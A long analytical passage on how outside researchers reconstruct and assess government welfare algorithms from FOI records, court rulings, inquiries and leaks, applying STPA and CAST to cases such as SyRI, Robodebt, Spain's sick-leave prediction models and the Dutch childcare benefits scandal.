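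Impact assessments, in which an agency sets out a system's risks and how it will limit them, should fill some of these gaps. Lighthouse rated them easy to get, but Amnesty International asked UDK, ATP, the ministry and four municipalities for theirs and received no findings from any of them. This doesn't show whether the assessments exist. A released assessment is the agency's judgement of its own system, often made before the system went into use. It can support a claim that officials knew about a risk, but it is poor evidence that they dealt with it.

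### Courts

Litigation is slower, and a government may still withhold information. Before suing over SyRI, Dutch civil rights groups filed an FOI request and got only part of what they wanted. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that the ministry decided in 2017 to keep the risk models secret. The groups served their summons in March 2018, and The Hague District Court ruled almost two years later.

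The state told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI was a simple decision tree for comparing existing files and did not learn from data. The court found that it couldn't assess this claim, because the state had not disclosed the risk model, its indicators or any other information that the judges could verify. The judges relied instead on the legislation, which showed that SyRI could use 17 categories of data, that a risk report could stay on file for two years, and that nobody had to tell the people concerned. This was enough for the court to find that the legislation violated the right to private life.

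The judgment is therefore strong evidence about SyRI's legal safeguards but almost no evidence about its accuracy. The judges assumed that the government was not using deep learning at the time, though they noted that the law allowed it. They made no finding on how many people SyRI wrongly flagged.

Some details did emerge in the proceedings. The state gave low water use as an example of a suspicious discrepancy, since it might mean that someone lives elsewhere with a partner. Vervloesem points out that a frugal household or a broken meter would also show low use. An analyst can use this example to build a plausible loss scenario, but not to estimate how often that scenario occurred.

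Lawsuits in Michigan produced more information about the state's unemployment system, MiDAS, which Feathers reports had a 93% error rate. But a decade after MiDAS launched, one lawyer who represented claimants was still unsure whether he had seen the formal algorithm.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) coded 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. The challenges cover seven areas, including government benefits, employment and housing. Challengers had "full" access if they obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they had outputs or could infer patterns, but lacked the inputs or the logic.

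| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access concerned online platforms, which an American law, Section 230, shields from liability. Stewart explicitly doesn't conclude from the other cases that evidence wins lawsuits, because they aren't a random sample. Lawyers turn down claims they can't prove, judges may grant access more readily to strong claims, and defendants often settle when damaging papers are about to come out. Government agencies and well-funded organisations had access in all 85 of their resolved cases, so the data can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of good lawyers.

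The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. This made a well-argued case more likely to count as one with access. SyRI shows how much the results depend on such choices. The challenge to it succeeded even though the risk model stayed secret. If SyRI is in the dataset, it must count as a case with at least partial access, because the only success Stewart records without access is a Californian case that public pressure resolved.

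The percentages are also uncertain. Only 11 resolved cases lacked access. If all 17 ongoing cases without access succeeded, the success rate for that group would rise from 9% to 64%, and if every ongoing case with access failed, the rate with access would drop to 72%. Together, these extreme assumptions would leave a gap of only eight points. One researcher did all the coding, and the paper's totals differ slightly between tables. A second table has seven failures with access instead of eight, and twelve without access instead of ten. The dataset is a good guide to where litigants get stuck, but researchers can't use it to estimate how much disclosing a model would improve the odds of success.

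### Inquiries, auditors and regulators

A public inquiry with compulsory powers can obtain much more information than a requester or the judges in the SyRI case did. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents. According to its overview, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The commission also heard 115 witnesses, and its work took ten months.

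Robodebt compared the income people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits. Averaging gives her 500 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income during the months when she had none.

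An outsider who knew about the averaging could find this flaw from the statute alone, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The commission could also find out what officials had known. In 2014 the social services department's own lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation, but by early March the proposal on its way to cabinet said none was needed and didn't mention averaging. In pilots that year, only about 40% of the people contacted responded, so officials could expect the system to average the incomes of most of the others.

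This is the evidence about beliefs and reasons that CAST needs, but desk researchers who rely on it also depend on the inquiry's choices. The public report runs to more than 990 pages but contains only a small selection from the documents. Besides explaining the failure, the commission had the task of referring individuals for possible civil or criminal action, which it did in a sealed chapter. An inquiry with that second task could stop once it finds someone to blame, a trap Leveson describes. The report also came late, in July 2023, after Robodebt had run in various forms for four years.

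Permanent watchdogs could in principle act sooner. Audit offices can survey a whole government, as the Netherlands Court of Audit did, but such a survey depends on what organisations report about themselves. The Danish data protection authority told Amnesty International that it could intervene only after an inquiry or complaint, but people rarely know that an algorithm selected them. Sweden's benefits agency introduced a fraud model in 2013. Computer Weekly reports that media outlets later found it largely ineffective at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud, and that the data protection authority published details of the model's use only in November 2025.

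A regulator's silence does not necessarily mean approval. The Robodebt commission found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner's office and the appeals tribunal had all failed to hinder the scheme, although each was supposed to act as a check on government.

### Leaks, personal data and interviews

Leaks can give researchers the files that agencies most resist releasing. Rotterdam officials accidentally sent Lighthouse the full training data inside a file of charts. In 2025 the American newsroom ProPublica published code and prompts from an AI tool used on Veterans Affairs contracts. Prompts are the written instructions given to a language model, so outsiders could read what the developer had asked for. Researchers still need to establish which version of leaked code an agency ran and for how long, and the code contains no record of what officials did with the results.

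People whom a system has scored can sometimes get information that journalists can't. European data protection law gives them a right to their own data, and Lighthouse's reporters asked welfare recipients to use that right. As the Pulitzer Center article describes, some learned which variables had produced their risk scores, and one man found that his mental health problems had counted toward his. A few such replies can confirm that a variable is in use, but they can't show how the model treats everyone else, especially when most of the people who ask were flagged.

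Interviews and official statements are often the only source on daily practice. Amnesty International sent UDK its findings on 17 October 2024, before publishing them, and received a first reply within two weeks. UDK said that it makes no automated decisions against citizens and that a caseworker reviews each case before any action. This states the rule clearly, but a researcher would need to know how often caseworkers dismiss a flag and how much time they have to review each case before counting the review as a safeguard.

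## How is a system model built from documents?

A rule such as UDK's requirement that a caseworker review each case takes up one line in a reconstruction. To judge how much it protects anyone, a researcher has to place it among the other commands and reports in the system. In STPA, the analyst does this in four steps: defining losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, listing the unsafe control actions, and working out how each could happen.

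A Spanish case shows the procedure. Spain's National Social Security Institute (INSS) uses predictive models to choose which people on sick leave a medical inspector should see. Family doctors in the regional health services sign people off work and usually end the leave, but the institute's inspectors can also end it. The Corner's *AIReF reports 60% surge in medical leave over last decade* gives the cost of sick leave as €16.5 billion in 2024, double the 2017 figure.

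### What is known, and from whom

Lighthouse Reports and the Spanish newspaper El Confidencial made the first public reconstruction. The timeline here comes from the reporter's slides, *How I found out about an AI system* (Dataharvest, 2024). An inside source was willing to talk in April 2022. The press office gave a four-line answer to questions in May, so the reporter filed an FOI request in September and got a reply in December. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Spain's AI Doctor*, the institute refused much of the request but released the models' variables and some performance evaluations. The team also interviewed more than a dozen officials and inspectors.

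Three official records have since added detail. *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2024), a ruling by Spain's transparency council (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno), quotes the agency's description of the models. *Resolución de 2 de enero de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2025), published in the official gazette (BOE), contains an agreement on sick-leave control between the institute and the Madrid region. *Resolución en materia de acceso a la información* (March 2026) is the social security IT department's (Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social) reply to a freedom of information request.

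Some of these sources are more trustworthy than others, so each element of the reconstruction below has a provenance label. The labels are a working convention of this report and are not part of STPA.

- **Documented:** an official record contains the fact.
- **Reported:** a journalist, interviewee or requester states it.
- **Inferred:** the analyst derives it from documented or reported facts.
- **Assumed:** the analyst supplies it so that the analysis can continue.

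| What is known | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There are two models, for first and for later appointments | Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno | Documented |
| The institute has used them since 2018 | Lighthouse Reports | Reported |
| Inputs include sex, age, illness, occupation and length of leave | BOE | Documented |
| Province has the largest relative weight | Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social | Documented |
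| The first-appointment model uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees | A requester, quoted by Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social | Reported |
| The last update was in November 2020 | Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social | Documented |
| The models picked out 77% of the cases in which inspectors ended the leave | Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno | Documented |
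| An inspector said that those who use the system daily can't explain what it is | Lighthouse Reports | Reported |

A documented claim can still be false. The 77% figure is the agency's own claim, which the transparency council only quoted. The council's formal order even misnames the institute as the National Statistics Institute.

Combining documents also involves inference. The Madrid agreement refers only to a "predictive tool" that the institute already uses. The tool is probably the same pair of models, but Oficina C's *Estudio de los modelos comparados de utilización o afectación* (2026), a briefing by the Spanish parliament's science office, lists three predictive uses of AI in managing sick leave: prioritising reviews, detecting anomalous behaviour and forecasting how long a leave will last. An analyst who treats every mention of prediction as the same system could easily mistake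 two programs for one.

The sources also disagree about the system's purpose. Lighthouse Reports describes algorithms used to guess who is shirking work, and cites a white paper in which the institute wrote of using big data to fight fraud. The reporter's slides describe predicting who is ready to return to work. The Olive Press' *How Spain’s Social Security system is using artificial intelligence* (2023) combines the two, with an inspector following up possible fraud. In a reply that the transparency council later quoted, the agency told a requester that the models only help fill inspectors' diaries with the cases most worth seeing. All of these could be accurate, since an institute may buy a tool to catch fraud and then use it to schedule appointments. The analysis below uses the scheduling description, because official records support it best, and treats the fraud purpose as a reported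 claim.

### Losses and hazards

Rismani and colleagues define a loss for AI systems as any case where something a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated. At least four losses matter here. A patient's health may get worse, or a patient who can't work may lose the benefit. The public may pay for leave that nobody needs any more. People may also face more checks because of their sex or where they live. The analyst chose these losses, and a patients' association might add others, such as the exposure of medical records.

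The analyst then looks for states of the system that could lead to these losses.

| Hazard | What it means | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Premature return | The leave ends while the patient is still unfit for the job | Worse health; lost benefit |
| Unreviewed leave | The leave runs longer than the illness requires and nobody examines why | Worse health; wasted money |
| Skewed selection | Reviews fall on people for reasons other than their health | Unequal checks |

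None of the hazards refers to an algorithm. An analyst who started from "the model makes a wrong prediction" would miss cases where the model ranks a patient correctly but an inspector then misjudges the patient. The hazards also cover only what the institute and the health services can control, such as whether a roofer is sent back to work with a half-healed knee, and not how dangerous the building site is.

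### The control structure

The next step is to draw who controls what. The table lists the structure from the top down. Where a row has two labels, the first applies to the command and the second to the feedback.

| Controller and what it controls | Command | Feedback | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry → institute | Signs agreements on sick-leave control | Spending and results | Documented; inferred |
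| Institute and IT department → score | Keep, retrain or withdraw the models | Monthly performance reports | Inferred; documented |
| Score → institute's inspector | Puts cases forward for review | Outcome of the review, compared with the model's probability | Documented; documented |
| Inspector → patient | Calls the patient in; ends or continues the leave | Examination and medical file | Documented; inferred |
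| Institute → regional health service | Sends selected cases and pays partly by response | Reviews carried out and their results | Documented; documented |
| Family doctor → patient | Starts, confirms or ends the leave | Consultations | Documented; inferred |
| Appeals body → inspector's decision | Overturns a wrong decision | The patient's complaint | Assumed; assumed |

The score is among the controllers, even though it is only a number, because it affects whom an inspector sees, and Leveson's argument about decision aids applies to it. The agency holds that inspectors are ultimately responsible for the decision. This is compatible with the table, in which only inspectors and doctors can end a leave.

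The most surprising row concerns the regions. Under the Madrid agreement, the institute regularly sends the regional health service a list of cases selected by the tool, and regional inspectors report back on what they did. The funding for all participating regions is about €315 million a year, and 3% of Madrid's share depends on this exchange. *Criterios Valoración Convenio IT 2026*, a document on the website of the mutual insurer Umivale Activa, shows that two of those three percentage points depend on the proportion of listed cases the region answers. If every region has the same terms, 2% of the total, or roughly €6.3 million a year, depends on answering the institute's lists.

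An analyst who drew only the institute's own chain of command would have missed this loop, because it appears in an agreement about sick notes, not in anything the institute released about its models. The opposite mistake would be to assume too much about the appeals row. A patient can presumably contest the end of a benefit, but the sources in the table above don't establish whether the IT department hears about successful appeals.

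### Unsafe control actions

The STPA handbook gives four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to two actions in the Spanish structure.

| Type | The program puts a case forward | The inspector ends the leave |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It leaves out a patient whose leave has stalled (unreviewed leave) | The inspector lets a recovered patient's leave run on (unreviewed leave) |
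| Given | It puts forward a patient who is still unfit, and the inspector takes this as a sign of recovery (premature return) | The inspector ends the leave of someone who can't yet do the job (premature return) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It puts a patient forward before the results of a scan are in (premature return) | The inspector decides before seeing those results (premature return) |
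| Continued too long or stopped too soon | It keeps putting forward more people from one province after the reason has gone (skewed selection) | Doesn't apply, since ending a leave is a single act |

The entries in the table are inferred. They describe ways the system could cause harm, and aren't evidence that any of them has happened. Each entry also has to specify the context in which an action is harmful. For example, selecting a sick person for review is harmless if the inspector has time to examine the patient and decide independently, but dangerous if the selection itself influences the decision.

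Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. An outside analyst has to choose among them, and another might choose differently.

### Two scenarios in full

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might occur. According to Rismani and colleagues, possible causes include missing feedback, a controller's mistaken process model and a poor decision rule. In the first scenario, an inspector ends a leave too early.

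1. A warehouse worker with a back injury has been off work for longer than is usual for that diagnosis (assumed).
2. The program puts the case forward, using inputs such as the worker's age, illness and occupation (inputs documented, result assumed).
3. The inspector can see that the program selected the case but doesn't know why (inferred from reported interviews).
4. The inspector takes the selection as a sign that the worker has probably recovered (inferred).
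5. The unit is short of staff, so the examination is brief (shortage reported, brevity assumed).
6. The inspector ends the leave, and the worker goes back and injures the same disc again (assumed).
7. The IT department compares the model's probabilities with the inspectors' decisions and counts this case as a correct prediction (inferred from the documented test).

The fourth step has the weakest support. Lighthouse's interviews suggest that some inspectors have a low opinion of the system, and an inspector who ignores the score can't be misled by it. The last step has much better support. In the reply that the transparency council quoted, the agency said it had checked the models against inspectors' final decisions, and such a test can't distinguish a mistaken discharge from a correct one.

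Under the Madrid agreement, the health service must promptly tell the institute when a new sick note is a relapse. The institute should therefore be able to get better feedback by counting how many people relapse soon after an inspector ends their leave. The test the agency described in its reply didn't use these relapse reports.

The other scenario is about a patient whom the program leaves out.

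1. A patient in Madrid waits four months for a knee scan (assumed).
2. Reviews of similar patients rarely end with a return to work, so the model gives the case a low priority (inferred from the way the agency tests it).
3. Regional inspectors may set aside cases that, according to the tool, don't need checking yet (documented).
4. The family doctor fills in a field on the sick note for leave that drags on because of a pending test (field documented, use assumed).
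5. The inspectors work through the institute's list first, because the region's payment depends on how many cases it answers and how fast (payment terms documented, effect inferred).
6. Nobody brings the scan forward, and the knee gets worse (assumed).

The documents also contain evidence against this scenario. The doctor's notice is supposed to trigger an immediate referral to a specialised unit, and the notices and units together account for 12% of the region's money, four times as much as the predictive list. A region that set its priorities by money would deal with the notices first. The scenario is therefore plausible only if the list is more pressing for some other reason, such as a deadline. An analyst can still use the scenario to write a safety requirement that a doctor's notice must lead to a review whatever the score. Someone inside the health service would have to say whether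 staff already do this.

### What stays blank

Four parts of the Spanish reconstruction remain largely empty, even after several FOI requests.

| Blank | Nearest public fact | Question that would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | The inputs ranked by weight | Which provinces and diagnoses raise a patient's priority? |
| Threshold | The tool selects cases by "provincialised indices" | Who sets these for each province, and how? |
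| Error rates | 77% of discharges found | How many of the selected patients were still unfit for work? |
| Inspector's process model | Inspectors can't explain the system | What does an inspector take a selection to mean? |

We can learn little from the 77% about how many selections were wrong. Suppose inspectors see 1,000 patients and end the leave of 200. A model that finds 77% of those 200 has picked 154 people correctly. If it also picked 100 people who were still unfit, 39% of its selections were wrong. If it picked 600 such people, 80% were wrong. A program that picked everyone would find all 200. Lighthouse Reports says that experts who read the released evaluations saw high numbers of false positives. Officials also conceded to its reporters that the algorithms are "not accurate".

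The decision logic is only partly hidden. A person who had read earlier disclosures asked why province had a weight of 1.0, against 0.034 for the median duration of a leave. Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social replied that these are relative weights, so province isn't thirty times more decisive in practice, and that the model considers inputs together. That correction is fair, but the department also said province may reflect organisational and operational differences between provincial offices. If so, the model may partly predict how an office works instead of how ill a patient is, which would make skewed selection a serious possibility. The weight doesn't show which provinces come out higher. The department withheld the values for each diagnosis because they could help people manipulate the model. It also withheld the monthly performance reports.

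In 2024, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno ordered the ministry to hand over the source code within ten working days. A year later, according to Oficina C, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets an electricity subsidy. That ruling should help future requesters. But code would fill only some of the blanks, and it would not show what inspectors believe. It would also be hard to analyse. The sick-leave models run to about 1.7 million lines, and the agency says that analysing them takes software licences and the complete data.

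An analysis that starts as early as Leveson and Thomas advise also begins with gaps, but a designer can fill them by making decisions. If nobody has chosen a threshold, for example, the analyst can write a requirement for it. When an outsider finds a gap, the agency usually made the decision years ago, so it is most useful to write down a question and the name of someone who could answer it.

### Several designs at once

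When the documents don't describe part of a system, analysts can learn more by writing down several designs that the sources allow and running the same scenarios through each. Three designs are worth comparing in the Spanish case. With fixed rules, the institute would review everyone whose leave has passed a set length. With a ranked list, inspectors would start at the top and stop when they had no appointments left. With a threshold, they would review everyone above a certain score.

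Each possibility has some support in the documents. The institute already gives family doctors tables with a standard length of leave for about 4,300 diagnoses, and the agreement rewards regions whose software warns a doctor when a leave exceeds the standard, so something like the fixed rule exists alongside the models. The agency's remarks about managing diaries suggest a ranked list. The "provincialised indices" in the Madrid agreement could be thresholds or provincial quotas.

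| Scenario | Fixed rules | Ranked list | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector takes selection as a sign of recovery | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A mistaken discharge counts as a correct selection | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A patient waiting for treatment is never selected | Unlikely, since long leaves qualify | Possible | Possible |
| A patient's chance of review depends on who else is ill that week | No | Yes | No |
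| A winter flu wave brings more cases than inspectors can examine properly | Possible | Unlikely, since they stop when the diary is full | Possible |
| Old differences between provinces keep influencing selection | Only if the rules use province | Possible | Possible |

An outsider can raise the first two scenarios without knowing which design the institute uses. The others depend on the design, and knowing what happens to the next case when an inspector's diary is full would settle much of the uncertainty.

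A design missing from the list can change the result of the comparison. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances suggests a fourth design, in which staff don't know whether the program selected a case and the referrals include a control group. An inspector would then have less reason to treat selection as a sign of recovery, so the first scenario would no longer hold in every design. The Spanish IT department does compare cases that the model prioritised with cases handled without it. But the inspectors Lighthouse interviewed receive the scores, so the fourth design is unlikely there.

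### When the harm has already happened

STPA covers every way the warehouse worker could come to harm, while CAST would start after the injury and examine only this case. The analyst records the unsafe action that occurred, for example that an inspector ended the leave on 3 March 2023, instead of going through all four types. The control structure has to show the system as it worked on that day. According to the documents, the model was last updated in November 2020, so the score must have come from that version.

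The main question in CAST is what this inspector believed and why the decision seemed sensible at the time, whereas in STPA it is enough that an inspector could plausibly take a selection as a sign of recovery. Evidence for CAST would include the examination notes, the screen the inspector saw and the number of patients booked in that morning. Lighthouse's interviews show that some inspectors couldn't explain the system, but using those interviews to explain this decision would be guesswork.

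Assumptions are also riskier in CAST than in STPA, because a wrong one may produce a false account of what a real person did. In STPA, a wrong assumption may add an impossible scenario, which wastes some time. If the file doesn't show what the inspector believed, the analyst should leave that cell empty and add a question, even though an answer would make the account read better.

### Using language models

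Much of this work is reading and filling in tables, and language models can help with both. They are useful for searching because officials don't always use the expected words. The clause on predictive analysis in the Madrid agreement never uses the word "algorithm", so a search for that word would miss it. A language model asked to find anything about choosing patients for review would probably find the clause. In a collection as large as the Robodebt commission's 958,000 documents, people might never read the relevant page without this kind of help.

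Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) also tested a language model on STPA itself. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They derived 1,159 hazards from 20 stakeholders and 145 losses, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They found hazards they wouldn't have thought of, such as the app sending people into ecologically sensitive areas. But this is a position paper with a single example, and nobody counted the hazards that the model missed.

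Raeisdanaei and colleagues review earlier tests in which half or fewer of the generated entries were correct. In their own test, humans defined the losses and hazards and drew the control structure, GPT-4o worked from this material, and an engineer discarded its bad suggestions. They report high accuracy, but their test case came from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018, so the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and a current one would probably make fewer errors than any of these studies found.

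When an outsider uses a language model to reconstruct a system, the model may also add safeguards that don't exist, and better models may not solve this problem. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest controllers that the trail app lacked, and it proposed a monitoring dashboard with automatic alerts. That idea is useful to a designer. But if a model completes the Spanish control structure in the same way, it may add an arrow from successful appeals to the IT department because a well-run system would have one, even if the Spanish system does not.

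As one precaution, the analyst can require an exact quotation and page number for every element labelled "documented", and have a simple program check that the quotation appears in the file. This catches invented passages, but a genuine passage can still fail to support the arrow it is cited for. When the requester asked for any assessment of sex bias, the Gerencia de Informática de la Seguridad Social answered that the system has supervision mechanisms aimed at ensuring non-discrimination. A language model could quote that sentence accurately as evidence for a feedback channel called "bias testing", even though it mentions no test, result or date. A person has to notice this before the arrow goes into the diagram.

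## What have system-theoretic studies of government algorithms found?

Other researchers have applied STPA, or the theory behind it, to government algorithms. Some had much less access than the Spanish records gave, and some had more. One team never saw the system it analysed, while another read a city's unpublished impact assessment and interviewed staff who handle such assessments.

### A stand-in for systems nobody could open

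Every American state has a programme that monitors prescriptions of opioids and other controlled drugs. In many states, doctors and pharmacists also see a machine learning score that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse these drugs. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) examined whether STPA could identify the social and ethical harms of such a score. The team, based at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so it analysed a "notional" one assembled from public user manuals, pharmacy workflows, training documents and state law.

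A composite is a sensible choice when many similar systems exist. The team confirmed that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states plus Washington, DC) used a machine learning score, and many of them bought it from the same company. An analysis of the composite might therefore apply to dozens of real programmes. But it might miss a safeguard that only one state has, so it can't show that any particular state's programme is unsafe.

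The researchers listed more than thirty losses and merged them into five groups, ranging from death and injury to "coerced criminality or unsafe treatment". Their most interesting finding is that doctors who feel judged by their patients' combined scores may refuse someone the most effective treatment to protect their own rating. A patient whom several doctors turn away may then buy drugs illegally, which is far more dangerous. An analyst can identify this risk from manuals because it depends on who sees which scores, not on how the model calculates them.

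They also found a mismatch between the programmes' stated goal and the score. The programmes are meant to prevent addiction and overdoses, but they think the score is optimised to reduce "diversion" (the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs). Diversion fell after states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths rose. However, they also cite state manuals that describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which is odd if the score was built to reduce diversion. Outsiders can't tell what the developers optimised without seeing the model.

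Jatho and colleagues had to take their error rates from the researcher A. E. Kilby, who had built models on similar data. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and these true positives made up 37% of everyone the model should have found. In a population of 100,000, the top 1% would be 1,000 people. The model would be right about 110 of them and wrong about 890, and it would miss almost 190 others it should have found. These figures describe Kilby's models, and the commercial score could be better or worse.

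The analysis is least specific about how developers build the score. The team lists the same nine of its ten hazards as possible results of a bad choice of objective, dataset or input variables. Without knowing which dataset the developers chose, the analysts could do little to narrow the list.

The paper's second case, on facial recognition in criminal investigations, draws on patents, company descriptions and government testimony. The analysis identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, including a scenario in which police arrest someone who merely looks like the suspect. The team stresses that STPA produces such scenarios "mechanically", but acknowledges that the failures were already well known and that earlier research had found the mismatch in the prescription score. Because the team already knew about some of these problems, it is hard to tell how much STPA would have discovered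 without that knowledge.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays allowances for childcare, rent and healthcare in advance and claims money back from people who turn out not to qualify. In the childcare benefits scandal, it treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes, and demanded sums that many could not repay. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

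*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) is a two-page conference paper from Delft University of Technology on how algorithmic systems contributed to the harm. The researchers used STPA rather than CAST, although the harm had already happened. They identified three mechanisms and matched each to a known safety problem.

The only source they cite for the facts of the case is PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021). The tax administration commissioned this investigation after shutting down the FSV, a database in which its staff had recorded suspicions about people since 2013. PwC pieced together the files of 450 people from about ten computer systems, then extrapolated to all 9,084 people whom the benefits directorate had registered between 2014 and 2019.

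**Uncoordinated control.** Several divisions wrote to the database under different rules. According to PwC, the benefits directorate entered a tip only if its staff thought it worth investigating, while two other directorates entered tips first and assessed them later. The database kept no log of who had viewed or changed an entry, and in the early years about 4,500 employees could read the database. The benefits directorate also filed people's own questions and requests under a category meant for inquiries from other public bodies. PwC estimates that about 200 people went on a monitoring list because of such an entry and then waited more than a month for certainty about their benefit.

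If someone was on the monitoring list, staff had to check every new claim or change by hand. Enbergs and colleagues add that risk models flagged any signal about a listed person, and that until 2019 the tax administration trained and tested those models on data from the list. This created a feedback loop: being on the list led to more checks, more checks made a finding of fraud more likely (rightly or wrongly), and the findings could shape the next model. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years, and about 400 stayed on it even after officials had concluded that they were entitled to their benefits.

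The researchers call this a "runaway" loop, one that amplifies its own effects. The 4.8 years show that people got stuck, but not that the number of fraud findings accelerated. To show acceleration, an analyst would need yearly counts of new listings and findings, ideally before and after each retraining. PwC also reports that, as far as it knew, the FSV database did not feed the benefits directorate's risk-selection model. This doesn't refute the runaway loop, because the monitoring list was a separate record. But drawing the database and the list as one box would add a second loop that PwC found no sign of.

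Staff could tick a box labelled "1x1" in the database. The tick signalled possible fraud that someone still had to assess, but debt collectors took it as proof. They refused income-based payment plans to people with the tick, who then had to repay their debt in at most 24 instalments, whatever they earned. PwC counted 4,108 people with the tick, 45% of those registered. About 1,000 of them were refused a personal plan or a debt settlement, though PwC couldn't establish how many of these refusals the tick had caused.

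PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), a draft from August of that year, had put the share with the tick at 27%, or about 2,500 people. The figure rose by about 1,600 people in three months, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a single report. The draft also mentions a 2014 work instruction that made an entry in the database a reason for debt collection staff to refuse debt settlement, because fraudsters should not be rewarded. Enbergs and colleagues describe the problem as a mistaken mental model caused by missing information. If the instruction was still in force, the collectors were also following their managers' written instructions, and explaining the tick to them would not have solved the problem.

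PwC's report has other limits as a basis for the analysis. PwC drew only on systems the benefits directorate made available and on conversations with its staff, and didn't judge whether the suspicions were justified. The report also covers everyone the directorate registered, whichever allowance they received, so it can't show how many of the parents wrongly accused over childcare allowance were affected by each mechanism. Enbergs and colleagues used a GPT-4 tool to search documents about the case, so they may well have read more than they cite, but readers can't trace what else they read.

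They conclude that the case demonstrates STPA's effectiveness at identifying complex interactions. But PwC had already described the misread tick, the inconsistent use of the database and the long stays on the list, so the paper is better evidence that STPA can organise such findings than that it can discover them. Although they worked from documents, their findings also depend on investigators who had inside access. PwC found more than 25 local copies of database extracts on a drive that the directorate had said was clean, and an FOI request would have been very unlikely to reveal them.

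### Two agencies and their surroundings

At the same conference, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe presented *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, a study of the two agencies that run much of Dutch social security, the UWV (unemployment insurance) and the SVB. Both use algorithms to award benefits and detect abuse. The researchers drew on documents and interviews, and combined STPA with actor analysis, a method from policy studies that maps who is involved in a problem, what they want and what power they have.

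They settled on six losses and three hazards.

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| An algorithm uses flawed logic | Wrongly assessed benefits; unjust or disproportionate investigations; inefficient help |
| An algorithm uses flawed information | People using benefits unjustly; wrongly assessed benefits; unjust or disproportionate investigations |
| People misunderstand the role of algorithms | People using benefits unjustly; people not using benefits they are entitled to; people unable to exercise their rights |

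An STPA normally turns hazards into constraints, which are limits that the system must respect to stay safe. For the empty house in January, a constraint might be that no room may fall below five degrees. Segeren and colleagues left specific constraints out of scope, adding that they were hard to formulate for such a broad system. For example, nobody could test the constraint "No algorithm may use flawed information." A useful constraint would have to name a decision and a dataset, such as "The UWV may not cut a benefit based on income data more than a month old." To write constraints like that, the researchers would have had to examine one process closely instead of two whole agencies.

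Actor analysis helped more with the politics. It showed that the agencies face conflicting demands, because they must serve people while policing them and tailor decisions while treating everyone equally. It also showed that the new national coordinator for algorithm oversight, a department of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had no formal powers at the time. In a control structure, an arrow from that department to the UWV would look like a command, although the department could only persuade.

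Only one of the study's eight interviewees worked at either agency. Segeren (2024), *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, the master's thesis behind the paper, lists one person with a leading role in the UWV's enforcement division and nobody from the SVB. The others came from bodies such as the national ombudsman, Amnesty International and the Court of Audit. The study is therefore stronger on how informed outsiders see the two agencies than on what caseworkers do in practice. Its scenarios describe how harm could arise, but they do not trace a case or estimate how often harm happens.

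Segeren wrote the thesis as an intern at Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and later joined the coordinating department, which the paper discloses. The thesis recommends, among other things, that supervisors get sufficient resources. This may be right, but it is also in the interest of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which is itself a supervisor.

### What practitioners worry about

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve Dutch professionals at ten organisations rather than analysing a particular system. Half of the professionals worked for bodies that use machine learning and half for bodies that supervise it. The researchers wanted to know which risks these people see and which they overlook, judged by Leveson's theory.

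The answers fell into five groups: complicated organisations, a weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and models, and complex systems. Some of the details would be very hard to find in a public document. In one case, a person kept receiving wrong decisions until officials brought everyone involved together and found that one organisation was misreading another's data. A supervisor described a model that was in use despite its very low accuracy. A data scientist complained that those who try hardest to be transparent "will be punished most", which may explain some of the empty fields in the registers.

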